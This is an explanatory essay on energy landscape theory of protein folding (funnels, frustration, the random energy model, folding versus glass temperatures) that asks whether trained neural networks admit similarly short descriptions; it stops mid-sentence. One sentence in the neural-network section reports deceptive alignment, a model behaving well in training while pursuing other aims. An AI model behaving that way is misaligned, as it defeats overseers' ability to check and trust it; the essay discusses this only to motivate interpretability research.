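# Funneled energy landscapes and minimal frustration: why protein folding has simple descriptions, and whether trained neural networks do too

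## Protein folding, energy landscapes and what counts as a simple description

Protein folding is the process by which a chain of amino acids settles into the compact three-dimensional structure in which it functions in a cell. The chain has from a few dozen to many hundreds of amino acids, of about twenty kinds, and its thousands of atoms constantly jostle one another and the surrounding water. Energy landscape theory, which Joseph Bryngelson, Peter Wolynes and other physicists and chemists began to develop in the late 1980s, offers a reason why such a complicated process often has a very short description. According to this theory, few of the attractions inside a natural protein conflict, so the chain's energy falls fairly steadily as it gets closer to its final structure.

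Artificial neural networks also have many parts that must work together, and training shapes them much as evolution shapes a protein's sequence. Researchers don't yet know whether training leaves a network's computation as easy to summarise as protein folding. The answer depends on which steps of the protein explanation also apply to networks.

### The native state and the fraction of native contacts

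Many proteins fold into their final structure, called the native state, without outside help. *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), the notes of a talk, describes how a completely unfolded protein regains its original structure and activity when returned to slightly salty water at neutral pH. The sequence and the solvent together must therefore be enough to determine the native state.

A native contact is a pair of amino acids that are far apart along the chain but side by side in the native state. The exact cut-off is a convention. *Native entanglement misfolding contributes to age-associated structural changes* counts two amino acids as a native contact if they are more than three places apart in the sequence and have any two non-hydrogen atoms within 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Q is the fraction of native contacts present in a given conformation (arrangement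 of the chain). *A Method for Assessing the Robustness of Protein Structures* calculates it in a typical way, scoring each native contact 1 if its two amino acids are closer than 1.2 times their native distance and 0 otherwise, then averaging the scores.

Take an invented chain of fourteen amino acids that folds back on itself like a hairpin and has five native contacts:

| Native contact | Snapshot A | Snapshot B | Snapshot C |
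|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5–10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Q** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.8** |

In snapshot A the hairpin has closed near the bend, and in snapshot B it has closed at the loose ends. The two shapes are quite different but have the same Q. Five contacts allow 32 patterns of ones and zeros, and ten of those patterns give Q = 0.4. Forming a contact that does not occur in the native state, such as one between amino acids 3 and 9, does not change Q. Q therefore leaves out most of the information about a conformation, and it is not obvious that the remainder should predict anything.

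### Levinthal's estimate

In the same 1969 talk, Levinthal gave an argument that made folding look impossible. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues give its simplest form in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*. If each of 100 amino acids has only two possible conformations, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conformations. At one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) each, a full search takes about 10¹⁸ seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe. Levinthal himself considered a protein of 150 amino acids with 450 adjustable angles and estimated 10³⁰⁰ configurations, of which a protein that folds in a few seconds could try at most about 10⁸. He concluded that local interactions form quickly and guide the rest of the folding.

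The weak point in Levinthal's argument is the assumption that all conformations are equally likely along the way. Bryngelson and colleagues remark that the same reasoning would prove that crystals never form. It describes an energy landscape that is flat except for a single hole at the native state, so nothing steers a random search. Real conformations differ in energy, and the chain spends more of its time in the lower ones, so the search has a direction if energy falls on average toward the native state. Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, compare the molecules to skiers scattered over a mountainside who reach the same valley by different routes. They also object to Levinthal's remedy of a specific folding pathway, because a path has a fixed starting point and an unfolded chain may start from almost anywhere.

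Rose's *Protein folding* treats the paradox as a back-of-the-envelope puzzle that Robert Zwanzig and colleagues settled by showing that a suitably biased search is fast enough. The arithmetic seems right, but it leaves open where the bias comes from. A flat landscape makes the search very slow, and Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai point out that a landscape full of deep, unrelated valleys does too. They expect a typical chain of mixed amino acids to have the second kind.

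### Energy, entropy and free energy

The energy of a conformation adds up the attractions and repulsions within the chain, together with the average effect of the water around it. The water matters a good deal. Two oily groups in water have a lower free energy when they are close together, and the result is an effective attraction between them. An energy landscape assigns such a solvent-averaged energy to every conformation. (Because the averaging takes in the water's own entropy, Bryngelson and colleagues at first call this quantity a free energy. In their equations they switch to "energy" and keep "free energy" for the quantity that also counts the chain's conformations.)

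Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of available conformations. An unfolded chain has an enormous number of them, while the native state has essentially one arrangement of the backbone, so entropy opposes folding while energy favours it. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, so a state can have a low free energy either because its conformations are low in energy or because there are very many of them. Heating gives entropy more weight, and the protein unfolds. At the folding temperature, the folded and unfolded states have equal free energy and are equally probable.

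Free energy is also a way of writing down probability. If P(Q) is the fraction of time that a molecule spends at a given value of Q, then

F(Q) = −kT ln P(Q),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy; kT is roughly the energy of a random thermal kick. (*F* = −*RT* ln *P*, the form in *Elucidation of the structural stability and dynamics of heterogeneous intermediate ensembles*, is the same relation per mole of molecules.) Rarely visited values of Q have a high free energy. For a fast-folding protein, Wolynes and colleagues put the barrier between unfolded and folded at about 3kT. Since e³ is about 20, the molecule is some twenty times less likely to be at the top of that barrier than at the bottom of the unfolded valley.

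A curve of F against Q summarizes the landscape by grouping all conformations with the same Q, as the table does with snapshots A and B, and shows only how often the molecule visits each group. A different coordinate groups the conformations differently, which can change even which state appears more stable. *Analysis of the Free-Energy Surface of Proteins from Reversible Folding Simulations* gives an example from a simplified simulation of the protein λ-repressor, which folded more than 600 times. A curve against the number of native contacts showed the unfolded state as slightly more stable. A curve from the same simulation against the average displacement of the atoms from their native positions showed the native state as slightly more stable, and the height of the barrier changed too. Wesołowski (2026), in *Multiscale frameworks for exploring protein energy landscapes*, warns that any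 such projection can put two conformations separated by a large barrier next to each other, or on the same spot. A smooth curve along one coordinate therefore doesn't prove that the underlying landscape is smooth.

### What a simple description has to do

An order parameter is a single number that summarises the state of a many-part system. A reaction coordinate is an order parameter that tracks the progress of a transition. Here, a simple description of folding must use only one or a few reaction coordinates and a handful of measured numbers to predict how fast the protein folds and where the bottleneck lies. The bottleneck is the transition state ensemble, the set of conformations that are as likely to fold next as to unfold. A simple description need not give the path of any atom or even the order in which contacts form.

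Socci, Onuchic and Wolynes (1996), in *Diffusive Dynamics of the Reaction Coordinate for Protein Folding Funnels*, give an example with numbers. They simulated a chain of 27 beads of three kinds on a cubic lattice. Its native state has 28 contacts, and their Q is the plain count, from 0 to 28. They measured the free energy at each value of Q and one diffusion coefficient, which expresses how quickly Q wanders while the chain keeps falling into small traps and climbing out. Twenty-four free energies and that one coefficient then gave a predicted folding time at each temperature. An even shorter formula needs, besides the temperature, only two numbers:

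folding time = 2π × τ × exp(ΔF/kT),

where ΔF is the height of the barrier and τ is the time over which fluctuations of Q in the unfolded state die away. Both versions reproduced the fastest simulated folding time to well within a factor of two, and both followed the slowdown at higher and lower temperatures. At the folding temperature an average run lasted more than three million simulation steps, nearly all of which the formula ignores.

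The two numbers came from simulations of the same chain, not from its sequence, so the result shows that they suffice but not that they are easy to obtain. A 27-bead chain is also much simpler than a real protein. Socci and colleagues expected small proteins to need perhaps a few more coordinates, such as the amount of helix and the degree of collapse, and large proteins to need separate coordinates for parts that fold on their own. Simulations that include every atom provide better evidence for Q. In *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013) found that Q located the transition states of all nine proteins they tested.

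Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object, either exactly or to a stated accuracy. Specifying one conformation of the chain in Levinthal's estimate takes 100 bits, one per amino acid, while specifying one of the 29 possible values of Q in the lattice model takes fewer than five. The saving is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Q can't be interpreted without the list of native contacts, so the count has to include that list. For real proteins, the list has become much easier to get now that machine-learning systems such as AlphaFold predict native structures from sequences. But knowing the native structure doesn't by itself give a short description of how the protein folds, and Wesołowski notes that folding pathways and rates remain hard to predict.

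### The corresponding question about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training examples. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

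Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned by describing what it computes in terms of its internal parts. The field has no agreed standard for success yet, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Description length gives at least one way to judge a description. A network with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits to write down. Its computation is compressible if a description with far fewer bits reproduces its outputs to a stated accuracy.

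Short descriptions matter for safety because behavioural tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. A description of the model's computation could cover untested situations, but only if it is short enough for someone to check, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the limits of human comprehension as one of the field's unsolved problems.

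The comparison between proteins and networks comes in part from protein scientists. Parra, Komives and colleagues (2025), in *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine*, introduce conflict in proteins by way of a simple memory network, and they liken natural selection to a slow kind of training that acts over generations instead of within one molecule's life. For the likeness to support a conclusion about short descriptions, though, a whole chain of claims has to hold:

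1. **Random chains are frustrated.** In most random sequences no single structure satisfies all the attractions at once, so many unrelated structures have nearly the same low energy. When cooled below its glass temperature, such a chain sticks in one of a few of them. Asked whether any random sequence of 150 amino acids must fold in a unique way, Levinthal already answered "Probably not."
2. **Selection removes frustration.** Evolution has kept sequences with far fewer conflicts than chance would give, which is the principle of minimal frustration. Bryngelson and colleagues expected some conflict to survive, since evolution selects for other things besides fast folding.
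3. **The result is a funnel.** Energy falls on average as Q rises, with bumps along the way.
4. **A funnel makes one coordinate adequate.** Conformations with the same Q behave enough alike for their differences to average out.
5. **Training does to networks what selection did to proteins.** This is the doubtful one. Gradient descent lowers a loss, and an ordinary loss contains no term for how briefly anyone could describe the result.

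Reviews often discuss the first three without separating them. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, for example, moves from selected sequences to a strong energetic bias toward the native state within a few sentences. But one can fail while the others hold. A chain might have a funnel for reasons that have little to do with selection, or have a funnel and still need more than one coordinate. A network might have a short description that doesn't come from anything like a funnel.

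## Frustration and why a random chain resists summary

The idea of frustration, a conflict that no single arrangement can resolve, comes from the study of magnets. A spin is an atomic magnet that points either up or down. Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2013), in *Frustration in Biomolecules*, consider spins that have a lower energy when they point opposite to their neighbours. On a square grid, a chessboard pattern of ups and downs satisfies every pair. On a triangle, no arrangement can, because if the first spin points up and the second down, the third must match one of them. Of the eight possible arrangements, six leave one pair unsatisfied and two leave all three, so six tie for the lowest energy.

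The standard example of frustration in a large system is the spin glass, a magnet with randomly conflicting couplings. *Protein folding and heteropolymers* traces the problem to alloys whose magnetic impurities sit at fixed random positions in a host metal. Some pairs of impurities favour parallel spins and others favour opposite spins, with no pattern. A spin glass has many arrangements with nearly the same low energy that differ in a large share of their spins. To move between them, the magnet has to flip many spins that were already satisfied, which raises its energy. Ferreiro and colleagues remark that some spin glasses never seem to reach equilibrium.

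### Conflict in a chain

Proteins have the same problem because their amino acids are joined in a chain. Oily (hydrophobic) amino acids have a lower energy in the interior, away from water, while water-loving (hydrophilic) ones usually have a lower energy at the surface. Suppose a hydrophilic amino acid has hydrophobic neighbours on both sides along the chain. If the neighbours go into the interior, they pull it in with them, which raises the energy unless it has a suitable partner there. If it stays at the surface, its neighbours stay there too. Bryngelson and colleagues add that when two distant hydrophobic amino acids come together, the amino acids next to them also meet, and in a random sequence many of these new pairs are a bad match. Local preferences can also conflict with the overall shape, as when a stretch that tends to coil into a helix lies where the shape needs a bend.

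A chain can't pass through itself, so two similar shapes with similar energies may have no easy route between them. Bryngelson and colleagues call this obstacle geometrical frustration, and it doesn't depend on mismatched pairs. Ferreiro and colleagues consider it a small part of the difficulty for chains as short as most proteins, and say that about 1 per cent of known protein structures have knots.

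Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate the effect of conflicting energies with two sequences of 27 units on a cubic lattice. Each unit is one of two types. Two units form a contact if they are next to each other on the lattice but not along the chain. A contact has an energy of −3 if the types match and −1 if they differ. The most compact shape is a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, which has 28 contacts. The ground state is the conformation with the lowest energy.

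| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contacts in the ground state | 28 | 24 |
| Weak contacts in the ground state | 0 | 4 |
| Energy of the ground state | −84 | −76 |
| Contacts that conformations just above it share with it | mostly 18 to 26 | 4 to 12 |
| Example | energy −78, shares 26 | energy −72, shares 9 |

The example for sequence A is the ground state with two contacts broken, since 26 strong contacts account for its whole energy of −78. The example for sequence B is closer to its ground state in energy (4 units above it instead of 6), but it lacks 19 of the 28 ground-state contacts. A chain that falls into this shape must undo most of its structure before it can refold. The low-energy conformations of A can all be described as its ground state with some contacts missing or changed, while each of B's needs a separate description.

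Only four of the 28 contacts are weak, but the number of unsatisfied contacts is a poor guide to how hard it is for a chain to settle into one structure. That depends on how close in energy the unrelated structures come to the best one. In a chain of 27 identical units, every contact is equally good, so nothing conflicts, but all the cubes (103,346 of them, according to Ferreiro and colleagues) tie for the lowest energy.

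### The random energy model

A real protein, unlike a small lattice chain, has too many conformations to list. In *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) therefore treated the conformations' energies as random numbers with the right statistics instead of calculating each one. They took this approach from the random energy model, a simplified spin glass that dates from 1980.

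The energy of a compact conformation is the sum of many contact energies, some favourable and some not. By the central limit theorem, these sums roughly follow a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE. ΔE measures how rough the landscape is. It is zero for a chain of identical units and generally grows with the number of different kinds of unit.

The number of conformations grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so it is convenient to write it as exp(S₀/k), where S₀ is the entropy of the chain when all compact conformations are equally likely. Multiplying this total by the Gaussian probability gives the expected number of conformations with energy near E. Leaving out a factor that matters little for long chains,

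W(E) = exp[S₀/k − (E − Ē)²/(2ΔE²)].

This number is enormous near the mean. Far enough below the mean it drops under one, which means that a typical chain has no conformation there at all. Setting W(E) = 1 gives the energy at which a random chain's conformations run out:

E_g = Ē − ΔE √(2S₀/k).

(Ferreiro and colleagues print this formula with the √2 in the denominator, which does not satisfy their own condition W = 1.)

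At temperature T, the chain visits each conformation in proportion to exp(−E/kT). Cooling therefore favours low energies, but there are fewer conformations to be had there. The product W(E) exp(−E/kT) is largest where the two effects balance, at the most probable energy

E_mp = Ē − ΔE²/(kT).

Putting E_mp back into W(E) gives the number of conformations that the chain actually visits, and therefore its entropy:

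S(T) = S₀ − ΔE²/(2kT²).

The entropy shrinks as the chain cools and reaches zero at the glass temperature,

T_g = √(ΔE²/(2kS₀)).

At this temperature E_mp equals E_g, so the chain has reached the bottom of its range of energies. Below T_g the entropy formula would give a negative value, which would mean fewer than one conformation. Instead, the chain stays in one or a few of its lowest-energy conformations, and further cooling changes very little. Pande, Grosberg and Tanaka found the same kind of freezing for chains with any number of unit types, using a different mathematical method, in *Freezing Transition of Random Heteropolymers Consisting of an Arbitrary Set of Monomers*.

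The 27-unit lattice chain provides a quick check of the formulas. With 103,346 cubes, S₀/k is the natural logarithm of 103,346, or about 11.5. Each contact has an energy of −1 or −3, with an average of −2, so 28 contacts give Ē = −56 and ΔE² = 28. The formulas, which ignore the sequence, then put E_g at about −81 and T_g at about 1.1 (in units where k = 1). Bryngelson and colleagues report quite similar values, with ground-state energies between −76 and −82 for four random sequences and a T_g of 1.17 estimated from the cubes.

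### How long a trap holds the chain

A chain in a low-energy conformation has to climb out of it before it can try another. Bryngelson and colleagues assume that most of the conformations one move away have about the average energy Ē. The climb is then Ē − E_mp = ΔE²/(kT), and the typical escape time is

t = t₀ exp[(ΔE/kT)²] for T above 2T_g,

where t₀ is the time that a large segment of the chain takes to move. The temperature enters as a square because cooling hurts twice: the chain sits in deeper traps, and it has less thermal energy for getting out of them.

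Below 2T_g, the quickest way out is often a rare neighbouring conformation with an unusually low barrier, so the escape time rises less steeply:

t = t₀ exp[S₀/k − ΔE²(1/kT_g − 1/kT)²] for T between T_g and 2T_g.

At T_g the second term vanishes, which leaves

t = t₀ exp(S₀/k).

The preprint of Bryngelson and colleagues' paper has a plus sign before the squared term in the middle formula, but it must be a minus. From the definition of T_g, (ΔE/kT_g)² = 2S₀/k, so at T = 2T_g the high-temperature formula gives t₀ exp(S₀/2k). The middle formula gives the same value with a minus sign, but with a plus it gives t₀ exp(3S₀/2k), which would make the escape time jump at 2T_g and then shorten as the chain cooled further. Socci and colleagues write the equivalent formula for the diffusion coefficient, which varies inversely with the escape time, and their signs are consistent with the minus. They also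 mention that the middle formula depends on assuming that the chain moves by the Metropolis rule, which always accepts a step down in energy and accepts a step up with a probability that falls with its height.

For the lattice chain, these formulas give an escape time of about 4t₀ at 4T_g, about 320t₀ at 2T_g and about 103,000t₀ at T_g. The last figure matches the number of cubes, so at the glass temperature leaving one trap takes as many moves as there are conformations in Levinthal's exhaustive search. Escape takes much longer for random chains the length of proteins. Ferreiro and colleagues put the entropy of a compact, partly helical chain at about 0.6k per amino acid, so a chain of 100 amino acids has about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, such conformations. A random chain of this length would need around 10¹³ moves to leave a typical trap even at 2T_g.

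### Self-averaging

A frozen chain is hard to describe briefly mainly because its behaviour is no longer typical of similar chains. Its slowness matters less, since a slow process can still be regular. Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate typical behaviour with brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. Any site in the metal can hold either a copper or a zinc atom, so no two pieces have the same arrangement of atoms, yet all pieces with the same proportions have practically the same density and hardness.

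Such properties are self-averaging, meaning that nearly every member of the ensemble has a value close to the average. *The looping probability of random heteropolymers helps to understand the scaling properties* (2016) gives the formal test, which is whether the standard deviation across the ensemble, divided by the mean, goes to zero as the system grows. Whether a property self-averages depends as much on the ensemble as on the property. For example, density self-averages over pieces of brass with one composition but not over all pieces of metal. Among chains with the length and composition of lysozyme, an enzyme found in egg white, the size of the collapsed globule probably self-averages, but the ability to catalyze lysozyme's reaction almost certainly does not.

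Above T_g, a random chain moves through enough conformations to sample its landscape fairly. How quickly it moves among them depends on ΔE and S₀, which are about the same for all sequences of one composition, so we can study one sequence and know roughly how the others behave. Below T_g, the chain reaches only a few conformations. Which ones it reaches and how long it stays in each depend on the exact sequence, and a single mutation can change both. In the frozen phase that Bryngelson and Wolynes describe, each chain in a solution keeps one definite conformation, but even chains with the same sequence do not all keep the same one.

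Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, give exact results for this loss of self-averaging. They calculate the probability that two copies of the same frozen system are in the same configuration. Averaged over many systems, this probability is 1 − T/T_g, but it varies widely from system to system, however large the systems are. At half the glass temperature, the average is 0.5 and their formulas imply a standard deviation of about 0.29, about the same as if the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

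Bryngelson and colleagues analyse simulations of six lattice sequences that show both kinds of property. At moderate and high temperatures, all six chains collapsed into a compact shape in nearly the same time. Their folding times differed greatly, because folding depends on the stability of one particular structure and so is sensitive to the sequence even above T_g. Even with each sequence at the temperature where it folds fastest, the slowest took six times as long as the fastest. Near and below T_g, the collapse times also varied more between sequences. The glass temperature varied little, from 0.96 to 1.09. Composition therefore predicts fairly well the temperature at which a chain will freeze, but not the shape it will freeze into.

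In *Free Energy Self-Averaging in Protein-Sized Random Heteropolymers*, Chuang, Grosberg and Kardar found that the total free energy was nearly the same for all random sequences of a given length, even below the freezing temperature. They enumerated every compact conformation of chains with 18, 27 and 36 units, using 500 sequences for each of the two shorter lengths and 120 for the longest. The relative differences between sequences shrank as the chains got longer. A protein designer can therefore judge a sequence by its energy in the target structure alone. The result is less useful for predicting rates, which depend exponentially on free-energy differences. If the barriers of two sequences differ by 5kT, which may be small compared with the total free energy, their rates differ by a factor of about 150.

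A frustrated chain resists summary in that no short description fits the whole ensemble. Above T_g, a few averages and the temperature are enough to describe how any sequence of a given composition moves among its conformations, but below T_g each sequence needs its own list of traps, their energies, and the times to move between them. Picking out one of the 103,346 cubes takes about 17 bits, and picking out one of 10²⁶ compact conformations takes about 87.

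The sequence itself is already a short description. The 27-unit chain has two types of unit, so 27 bits specify it completely, and everything else follows from the sequence and the contact energies. But anyone who has only the sequence must still search for the low-energy conformations, much as someone who has a neural network's weights must still work out what the network does. Bryngelson and colleagues note that finding the lowest-energy conformation of an arbitrary sequence is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which the known methods can take exponentially long. This result concerns the worst case, and particular sequences may be easy. For a frozen random chain, though, the statistical shortcut no longer works, so the search is still necessary.

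### What changes when energies are correlated

The random energy model treats the energies of different conformations as independent, which is wrong for similar ones. Sequence A's conformation at −78 has a low energy because it shares 26 contacts with the ground state. Bryngelson and Wolynes defended the assumption on the grounds that changing a single amino acid's conformation brings very different parts of the chain together. Derrida and Mottishaw describe a magnet that would satisfy the assumption exactly in the limit of large p, where p is the number of spins in each interaction. The correlation between the energies of two arrangements is qᵖ, where q is their overlap (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated). For an overlap of 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 when spins interact in pairs and 0.12 when they interact in groups of twenty. It disappears only for very large groups, whereas the contacts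 in these lattice chains are between pairs.

Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes, in *Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels*, restore the correlations between the energies of similar conformations. If one conformation has energy E_n, another that is equally compact and shares a fraction Q of its contacts has an expected energy of Ē + Q(E_n − Ē), with variance ΔE²(1 − Q²). A conformation with very low energy is therefore surrounded by others with fairly low energy, so a trap becomes a basin containing many conformations. There may also no longer be a single glass temperature, because the chain can become confined to smaller and smaller basins as it cools, with a different glass temperature for each size.

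Some random chains freeze more abruptly than others. Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes (1997), in *Statistical mechanics of correlated energy landscape models for random heteropolymers and proteins*, found that correlations in the energy landscape make freezing more gradual, though part of the sudden jump remains unless the chain is loosely packed. Montanari's *The Phase Diagram of Random Heteropolymers* finds that, depending on how the units are correlated along the sequence, the chain either freezes abruptly or passes smoothly into a "soft glass" that stiffens as it cools.

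A real chain probably escapes traps more easily than in the random energy model. Socci and colleagues call the uncorrelated landscape a caricature, because the chain may leave a trap by loosening one local cluster after another instead of changing its whole shape at once. The model's main results still seem to hold, since Plotkin and colleagues say their earlier work on random chains suggested only quantitative changes from the simpler model. Ferreiro and colleagues say that conformations within a basin interconvert without large barriers and that there are far fewer basins than conformations. Listing basins instead of conformations therefore shortens the description considerably, but below the glass temperature each random sequence still needs its own list.

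## How a bias toward the native state makes one coordinate enough

Natural proteins fold reliably, so they can't be typical random chains. Bryngelson and colleagues describe the difference with two postulates from Bryngelson and Wolynes's 1987 model. The first is that contacts absent from the native state have random energies, so a misfolded protein behaves much like the random chain of the random energy model. The second, a quantitative form of the principle of minimal frustration, is that native contacts are more stabilising than expected by chance. A particular native contact may still raise the energy, but the mean energy of the conformations falls as they become more like the native state.

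### Free energy as a function of similarity

Let n be any measure of similarity to the native state that runs from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (the native state). Q is one such measure. Bryngelson and Wolynes originally used another, the fraction of amino acids in their correct local conformation. All conformations with the same n form a layer, and each layer has its own mean energy Ē(n), roughness ΔE(n) and entropy S₀(n).

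If the energies within a layer follow a bell curve, the results for a random chain apply to each layer separately. The most probable energy in the layer is Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/(kT), and the entropy of the conformations that the chain actually visits there is S₀(n) − ΔE(n)²/(2kT²). Subtracting T times this entropy from the energy gives the free energy:

F(n) = Ē(n) − ΔE(n)²/(2kT) − T S₀(n).

The first term favours folding, and the last, the entropy term, opposes it. The middle term comes from the traps. In a rough layer the chain can settle into conformations well below the average energy, which lowers the layer's free energy. If the roughness shrinks toward the native state, as seems likely, this term also favours the unfolded chain, especially at low temperatures.

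At high temperatures the entropy term dominates and F has a single minimum near n = 0. At low temperatures the single minimum is near n = 1. In between, F can have two minima separated by a barrier, but only if its three terms don't all change in proportion to n. If they did, F would be a straight line that tilts one way or the other.

Plotkin and Onuchic (2002), in *Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory*, explain the source of the mismatch. The first native contacts to form in a loose chain close long loops, which greatly reduces the chain's entropy. Later contacts mostly close the shorter loops that remain, so they reduce it less. Suppose that halfway to the native state a chain has gained half of the energy but has already lost 60 per cent of its entropy. If its total entropy is 24k, the 10 per cent difference creates a barrier of about 2.4kT.

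A protein can fold slowly even if its energy falls steadily toward the native state. Plotkin and Onuchic consider a model in which each of the 110 amino acids of barnase, a bacterial enzyme, switches independently between a native and a non-native form. The native form of each is favored by 0.18kT, its share of the protein's measured stability. Folding in this model takes about a billion years, because there are so many ways to choose which half of the amino acids is native that the chain stays stuck about half folded. To fold in a millisecond, it would need about eight times the measured stability. Yet all conformations with the same number of native amino acids have the same energy, so that one number describes the chain perfectly. A protein can therefore have a short description and still fold slowly. In real proteins, amino acids that touch tend to become native together, which removes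 most of these half-folded combinations.

### The folding temperature and the energy gap

At the folding temperature T_f, the folded and unfolded minima have the same free energy. The native state has essentially one backbone conformation, so its free energy is simply its energy, E_N. Setting this equal to the free energy of the unfolded but compact chain gives

E_N = Ē − ΔE²/(2kT_f) − T_f S₀.

The definition of the glass temperature implies ΔE² = 2kS₀T_g². Write δE for the energy gap Ē − E_N between the average compact conformation and the native state, and r for the ratio T_f/T_g. Then

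δE/(kT_g) = (S₀/k)(r + 1/r).

Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997) derive the same gap in *Theory of Protein Folding* but leave out the 1/r when they solve for the ratio. This shortcut is rather rough for real proteins, giving r = 2.2 where the full formula gives 1.6.

Bryngelson and colleagues estimate about 1.5 compact backbone conformations per amino acid, so a protein of 60 amino acids has 1.5⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰. S₀ is then about 24.3k, and the gap is 48.7kT_g at r = 1 and 54.1kT_g at r = 1.6. A random chain of the same composition runs out of conformations at exactly 48.7kT_g below the mean. A native state only 11 per cent deeper than the best structure of a random chain therefore raises the folding temperature to 1.6 times the glass temperature. The first 1 per cent of extra depth raises r to 1.15.

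At T_f, the native state lies 33.8 kT_f below the mean energy. Entropy favors the unfolded state by 24.3 kT_f and roughness by another 9.5 kT_f, for the same total, so the two states are equally probable. If the temperature drops by 10 per cent and the energies stay the same, the native state becomes about 4.6 times as probable as the unfolded one. If it rises by 10 per cent, the unfolded state becomes about 4.2 times as probable as the native one.

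The important energy gap is between the native state, along with its slight variants, and the lowest-energy unrelated structure. In the 60-residue example this gap is 5.5kT_g, or about 3.4kT_f. The gap between the native conformation and the next one up in energy is much less informative, because that next conformation is usually one of the slight variants, and falling into it does no harm.

### How large the ratio is

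Onuchic and others estimated the figure of 1.6 in 1995 (summarised in Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai, 1995). They took the entropy from a theory of helix formation in collapsed chains, the slope of the funnel from the condition of equal free energies at T_f, and the roughness from measurements of how fast collapsed, denatured proteins rearrange. The result matched the ratio for lattice chains with three kinds of unit.

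Estimates of T_f/T_g are imprecise. Plotkin and Onuchic repeat the calculation for α-lactalbumin, a milk protein whose collapsed form rearranges in between a millisecond and ten seconds, and get 1.4 to 1.9. That calculation treats the energies of similar conformations as independent. Including correlations lowers the estimate to between 1.1 and 1.4, and cooperative interactions, in which several amino acids must come together before the energy drops, raise it again. The ratio has been measured more directly in bulk legumin, a seed protein. Onuchic and colleagues report that the native material melts at around 410 K and the denatured material turns glassy at 320 K, which gives a ratio of 1.3. They consider this an underestimate for single protein molecules in water. T_f is above T_g in all these estimates, though only slightly in some.

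The six two-letter lattice chains that Bryngelson and colleagues analyse fall on both sides of r = 1:

| Ground-state energy | T_f | T_g | T_f/T_g | Fastest folding time (millions of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −84 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 20 |
| −84 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 16 |
| −82 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 23 |
| −80 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 52 |
| −80 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 93 |
| −76 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 97 |

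The chains with higher T_f/T_g ratios fold faster. This correlation follows partly from how Bryngelson and colleagues defined T_g here. They took it as the temperature at which folding becomes very slow, so a slow folder tends to get a higher T_g. But most of the variation in the ratio comes from T_f, which they obtained separately from equilibrium populations.

### Why conformations with equal Q are interchangeable

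Although conformations with the same Q can look quite different, Q is enough if the chain passes through so many of them that only their averages matter. The ratio r determines how many it passes through. At T_f the entropy of the visited conformations is S₀(1 − 1/r²). For the 60-residue protein at r = 1.6, this is 14.8k, which corresponds to about 2.7 million conformations in the unfolded state. At r = 1.1 it is 4.2k, which corresponds to about 70 conformations.

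Plotkin and Onuchic show that the number of conformations at a given energy varies from sequence to sequence by a fraction of about one over its square root. The variation is about 12 per cent for 70 conformations and below 0.1 per cent for 2.7 million. When the number is large, the free energy of the disordered part of the chain is therefore self-averaging, meaning that it is nearly the same for every sequence. The energy of the folded part and the entropy of the loops attached to it do not average out, because they depend on the particular native structure. As a result, F(Q) differs from protein to protein, including in the height and position of its barrier.

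The average becomes less reliable as folding proceeds. If entropy and squared roughness both shrink in proportion to 1 − Q, only about 380 visited conformations remain at Q = 0.6, and the variation grows to 5 per cent. Close to the native state, too few conformations remain for any average to be reliable.

Time matters as well. The chain has to mix among the conformations in one layer before it moves far along Q. Above T_g it usually does, because escape from a trap is quick compared with folding. If each elementary move also changes Q only slightly, Q drifts down the slope of F while random kicks push it back and forth, much like a grain of dust in a liquid. Socci and colleagues write this as a diffusion equation for the probability P(Q, t) of finding the chain at Q at time t:

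∂P/∂t = ∂/∂Q { D(Q) [ ∂P/∂Q + P ∂(F/kT)/∂Q ] }.

The first term in the square brackets spreads the probability out, and the second moves it toward lower free energy. The diffusion coefficient D(Q) sets the speed of both. Solving for the average time to reach the folded state gives

folding time = ∫ dQ ∫ dQ′ exp{[F(Q) − F(Q′)]/kT} / D(Q),

where Q runs from the unfolded to the folded value and Q′ from 0 to Q. The largest contributions come from pairs in which Q is at the top of the barrier and Q′ is in the unfolded valley. When there is a clear barrier, the result is close to the simpler formula of Bryngelson and colleagues,

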